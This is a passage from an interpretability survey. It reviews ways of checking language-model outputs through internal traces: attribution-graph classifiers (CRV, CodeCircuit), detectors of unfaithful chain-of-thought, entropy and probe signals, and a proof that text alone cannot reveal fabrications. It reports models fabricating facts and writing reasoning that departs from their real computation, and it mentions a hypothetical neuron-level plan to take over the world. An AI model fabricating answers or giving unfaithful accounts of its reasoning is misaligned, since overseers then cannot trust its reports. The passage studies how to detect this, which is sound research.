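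Nanda's other objection to the optimistic reading of neurons also concerns combinations. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Someone with accurate descriptions of both neurons would learn nothing about the plan. Checking one output narrows the search, because only the neurons active on that input can have combined to produce it, but 286,000 neurons still form about 41 billion pairs.

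The connections between readable parts can be misleading too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies what happens when learned features share a residual stream that has fewer dimensions than features. Two unrelated features can appear strongly connected, just as A and B in the triangle affect each other's readings by −0.5. Such a connection may never matter, because the two features are never active on the same text. Anthropic's researchers had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. Someone reading the whole network's weights has to work out which connections are real, but someone tracing one prompt can ignore every connection from a feature that is inactive there.

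Both hidden neurons of the XOR network are fully readable. But in the version with a ReLU on the output, the effect of ablating h₁ at (1, 1) depends on whether h₂ has also been ablated, and a better description of h₁ could not remove that dependence. Anyone checking the output also has to look at h₂, whose value at (1, 1) is 1.

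## Recognising a faulty output from its internal trace

A person may be able to tell that something went wrong without working out what every component did. When the XOR network's inputs are 0 or 1, its hidden neurons take only the value pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). If a hardware fault held h₂ at zero, the input (1, 1) would produce the pair (2, 0) and the wrong output, 2. Anyone with a list of the three normal pairs would notice the fault without knowing what either neuron does.

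A language model that makes a mistake is usually running normally, so its mistakes don't produce impossible internal states. But right and wrong outputs might still differ on average in their traces, the records of the internal activity that produced them. If they do, a program could learn the difference from labelled examples. It would judge each trace as a whole, so it would not need to work out how much each interdependent component contributed to the output.

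### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this idea at Meta on Llama 3.1 8B. The model solved problems in writing, and their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), judged each written step separately:

1. Replace each MLP layer with a transcoder that has 131,072 learned features, of which at most 128 are active at any token.
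2. Draw an attribution graph at the last token of the step, and keep the part responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output.
3. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of statistics. Some are overall figures, such as the number of active features and the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Others describe how active and influential the nodes are, or the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected.
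4. Give the statistics to a classifier made of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The classifier returns a score for how likely the step is to be wrong.

The problems were Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions, and mathematical word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For the expressions, the researchers kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was right. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model alone. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because a later calculation can be correct in itself but use a wrong number from an earlier step.

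They measured success in two ways. The AUROC, which earlier sections call the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. The false positive rate at 95 per cent detection is the share of correct steps that the classifier flags as wrong when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Problems | Wrong steps | AUROC, best rival | AUROC, CRV | False positives, best rival | False positives, CRV |
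|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 88.4% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 63.3% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 86.3% | 79.6% |

The baselines used the model's output probabilities or simpler summaries of its internal activity. They included probes, which are small classifiers trained directly on a layer's activations. On two of the three tasks, the probes worked best on the first layer's input, before the model had computed anything from it. The probes were weak baselines, so CRV's lead over them may overstate the benefit of building graphs.

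### The cost of false alarms

Of 10,000 Boolean steps, 20 are wrong. To catch 19 of them, the classifier must also flag about 7,900 correct steps. A flagged step then has a 0.24 per cent chance of being wrong, hardly more than the 0.2 per cent chance for a step picked at random.

The method works better on arithmetic. Of 10,000 steps, 120 are wrong, and catching 114 of them also means flagging about 3,700 correct steps. A flagged step has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 1.2 per cent for all steps and about 0.1 per cent for unflagged ones. At this threshold, the method is therefore more useful for confirming that a step is right than for showing that it is wrong. Plots of the graph statistics for GSM8K show a similar asymmetry, since wrong steps fall within the range of right ones, but some right steps fall in a region that contains no wrong ones.

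A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed errors. Averaged over all detection rates, 29 per cent of the arithmetic steps that CRV flagged were wrong, compared with 6 per cent for the best competing method. For Boolean steps, CRV's average was only 1 per cent.

A simple program can check Boolean and arithmetic steps with very little computation, whereas CRV needs a full set of transcoders and a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues therefore present CRV as a scientific instrument that requires too much computation for routine checking. A method like this would be more useful for word problems, which a simple program cannot always check, but CRV's AUROC was lowest on them.

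### What the classifier recognises

The shape of the graph mattered least. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics about shape raised the false positive rate from 37 to only 39 per cent, while leaving out those about the nodes' activity and influence raised it to 49 per cent.

The classifier can also predict an error before the model writes the step. Graphs drawn at the end of the previous step gave an AUROC of 0.86 on arithmetic, and on GSM8K they did as well as graphs drawn after the step. So the classifier may partly be detecting that the next step is hard, rather than an error in carrying it out. However, CRV still outperformed the other methods among expressions with the same number of operators, so expression length does not explain its success.

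A classifier trained on one task works poorly on another. One trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.46 on Boolean problems, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance (0.65, 0.91 and 0.71). Checking a new kind of output therefore requires labelled errors of that kind.

Other studies of graph shape give mixed results. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that, among answers based on retrieved documents, correct ones had deep, dense and widely spread graphs, while wrong ones had shallow, sparse graphs centred on a few nodes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) looked only at failures, and the graphs of 23 of them did not fall into clear groups. Even if shape can show that an answer is wrong, it may not show the kind of mistake.

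### Lines of program code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to programs written by Gemma-2-2B, with one graph per line of code. The AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, while the best competing methods scored between 0.51 and 0.59. A classifier trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53 to 0.62.

The labels make these figures hard to interpret. He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the programs rather than running them, and told it to mark every line after the first mistake as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong, and a classifier could do fairly well just by recognising them. The graph statistics could help it recognise them, because they include the number of active features, which normally grows with the length of the text. This might also partly explain why the AUROC rose to nearly 0.92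 for the longest programs.

In one example, the model wrote a binary search that set the upper bound to the midpoint instead of the position just below it. Suppressing one learned feature made the model write the correct line. Running the original program would also have exposed the bug, since it loops forever when searching for 1 in a list containing only 2.

### Stated reasoning that departs from the computation

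A trace can also help check whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) save computation by tracing only a few tokens per sentence, choosing those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. A neural network summarises each sentence's graph as a list of numbers. The method then compares the relationships between sentences in these summaries with those in the model's ordinary activations. A large mismatch counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

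This method correctly classified 69 to 78 per cent of the answers across four sets of questions. A language model given only the text correctly classified 53 to 74 per cent. CRV, adapted to the same task, scored 68 and 63 per cent on two of the sets and ran out of memory on the other two.

However, people assigned the labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. They could not observe the model's real reasons, so the detector learned to reproduce their judgements. The hint experiments described earlier would provide more reliable labels, because the experimenter knows what changed the answer.

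### Entropy and activation probes

A model computes its next-token probabilities anyway, so measuring their entropy takes much less computation than drawing graphs. Mason and Anand put the extra computation at about 2.4 per cent. They also tested entropy as a way to choose which answers to check. Half of their 200 questions had no answer, and the models responded correctly 75.8 per cent of the time, either by answering or by declining to. Checking the 30 per cent of answers that were most suspect by entropy, and withdrawing the fabrications, raised this to 90.2 per cent. Choosing which answers to check by their length instead raised it to 87.6 per cent, so most of the gain did not require any internal signal.

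Entropy did much worse on the reasoning steps in the CRV study, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.60. That study measured entropy at only one token per step, and arithmetic errors may produce lower entropy than invented facts. Entropy may also become less useful as models learn to decline unanswerable questions, because a learned "I don't know" has low entropy, like a confident correct answer.

Probes need labelled examples but no transcoders or graphs. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether long mathematical solutions by two Qwen3 models would end in the right answer (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*). The probe scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only properties of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

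To find where each wrong solution failed, the researchers also restarted the model from many points in the solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In some solutions, the success rate fell to almost zero after one step. Of the larger model's solutions with such a step, the probe gave 81 per cent at least an even chance of being correct. No single probe located that step more accurately than a rule that used only the solution's length. A low probe score is therefore some evidence that an answer is wrong, but it is little help in locating the mistake.

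### Whether text alone could be enough

Internal signals are worth using only if the text leaves out something a checker needs. As mentioned earlier, Mason and Anand proved that text cannot reliably reveal fabrications. Their proof has two parts.

The first part assumes that the model's response depends only on the question, and that the question has an answer in one possible world but not in another, as with the question about Dr Yamamoto's study. An honest model must answer correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world, and decline to answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the second. But the question is the same in both worlds, so the model's probabilities are too. The probabilities of answering correctly and of declining would then add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 if ε is below ½, so no model can be honest in both worlds.

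The second part lets the model consult documents. A supervisor who lacks the resources to check a response must reward it equally whether it is true or invented, so training cannot teach the model to give such responses only when they are true. Adding more judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passes on.

The first part gives no reason to prefer internal signals. With the same weights and question, the internal activity would be identical in both worlds too, so a trace could not be used to tell them apart. The proof also assumes the same model in both worlds, although if the study existed, it might have been in the model's training data. Internal signals can help only if recalling a fact and inventing one are different computations that produce similar text. The entropy results suggest that they often are, though Mason and Anand leave open whether training could remove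 the difference.

### Correlations and interventions

The main objection to all these classifiers is that they learn whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be the fault itself. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. Differences in task formatting explained the whole result, and experiments on the model found no link between what the probes detected and how it reasoned.

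The same problem may affect a medical study by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability without actionability*. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated urgent cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, although the model's answers caught only 65 of 144 urgent cases. The researchers concluded that the model contained far more information about urgency than its answers showed. But 132 of the 200 cases written by a doctor were urgent, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages from patients, so a rule that used only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

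Another weakness of labels based on correctness is that a classifier trained on them would learn to accept a COVID-19 diagnosis that was correct only because of the metal marker.

Zhao and colleagues answer the objection with two interventions. In the first, the model was asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It worked out 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the second, they corrected a mistake with a minus sign by strengthening a multiplication feature.

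These experiments are good evidence that the features contributed to the two errors. They provide less evidence about the classifier, which uses summary statistics that do not include what any feature represents. A person had to recognise that multiplication was the problem. The multiplication feature's activity was wrong only in relation to the rest of the expression, since the correct solution also multiplies, one step later.

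Zhao and colleagues do not report how often such corrections fail, or whether altering random features would also work. Basu and colleagues measured both in a model built around named medical concepts. Suppressing the concepts associated with danger corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but reversed 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and reversed 29. In Qwen, the most successful intervention corrected 19 of 79 missed emergencies and reversed 4 of 65 correct detections.

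Altering a model's internal features can correct an error by accident. To check a single flagged step, a researcher can therefore alter the suspected feature and, separately, several random features by a similar amount. If only the first change corrects the step, that is evidence that the suspected feature contributed to this error, even if the classifier that flagged the step relied on a correlation.
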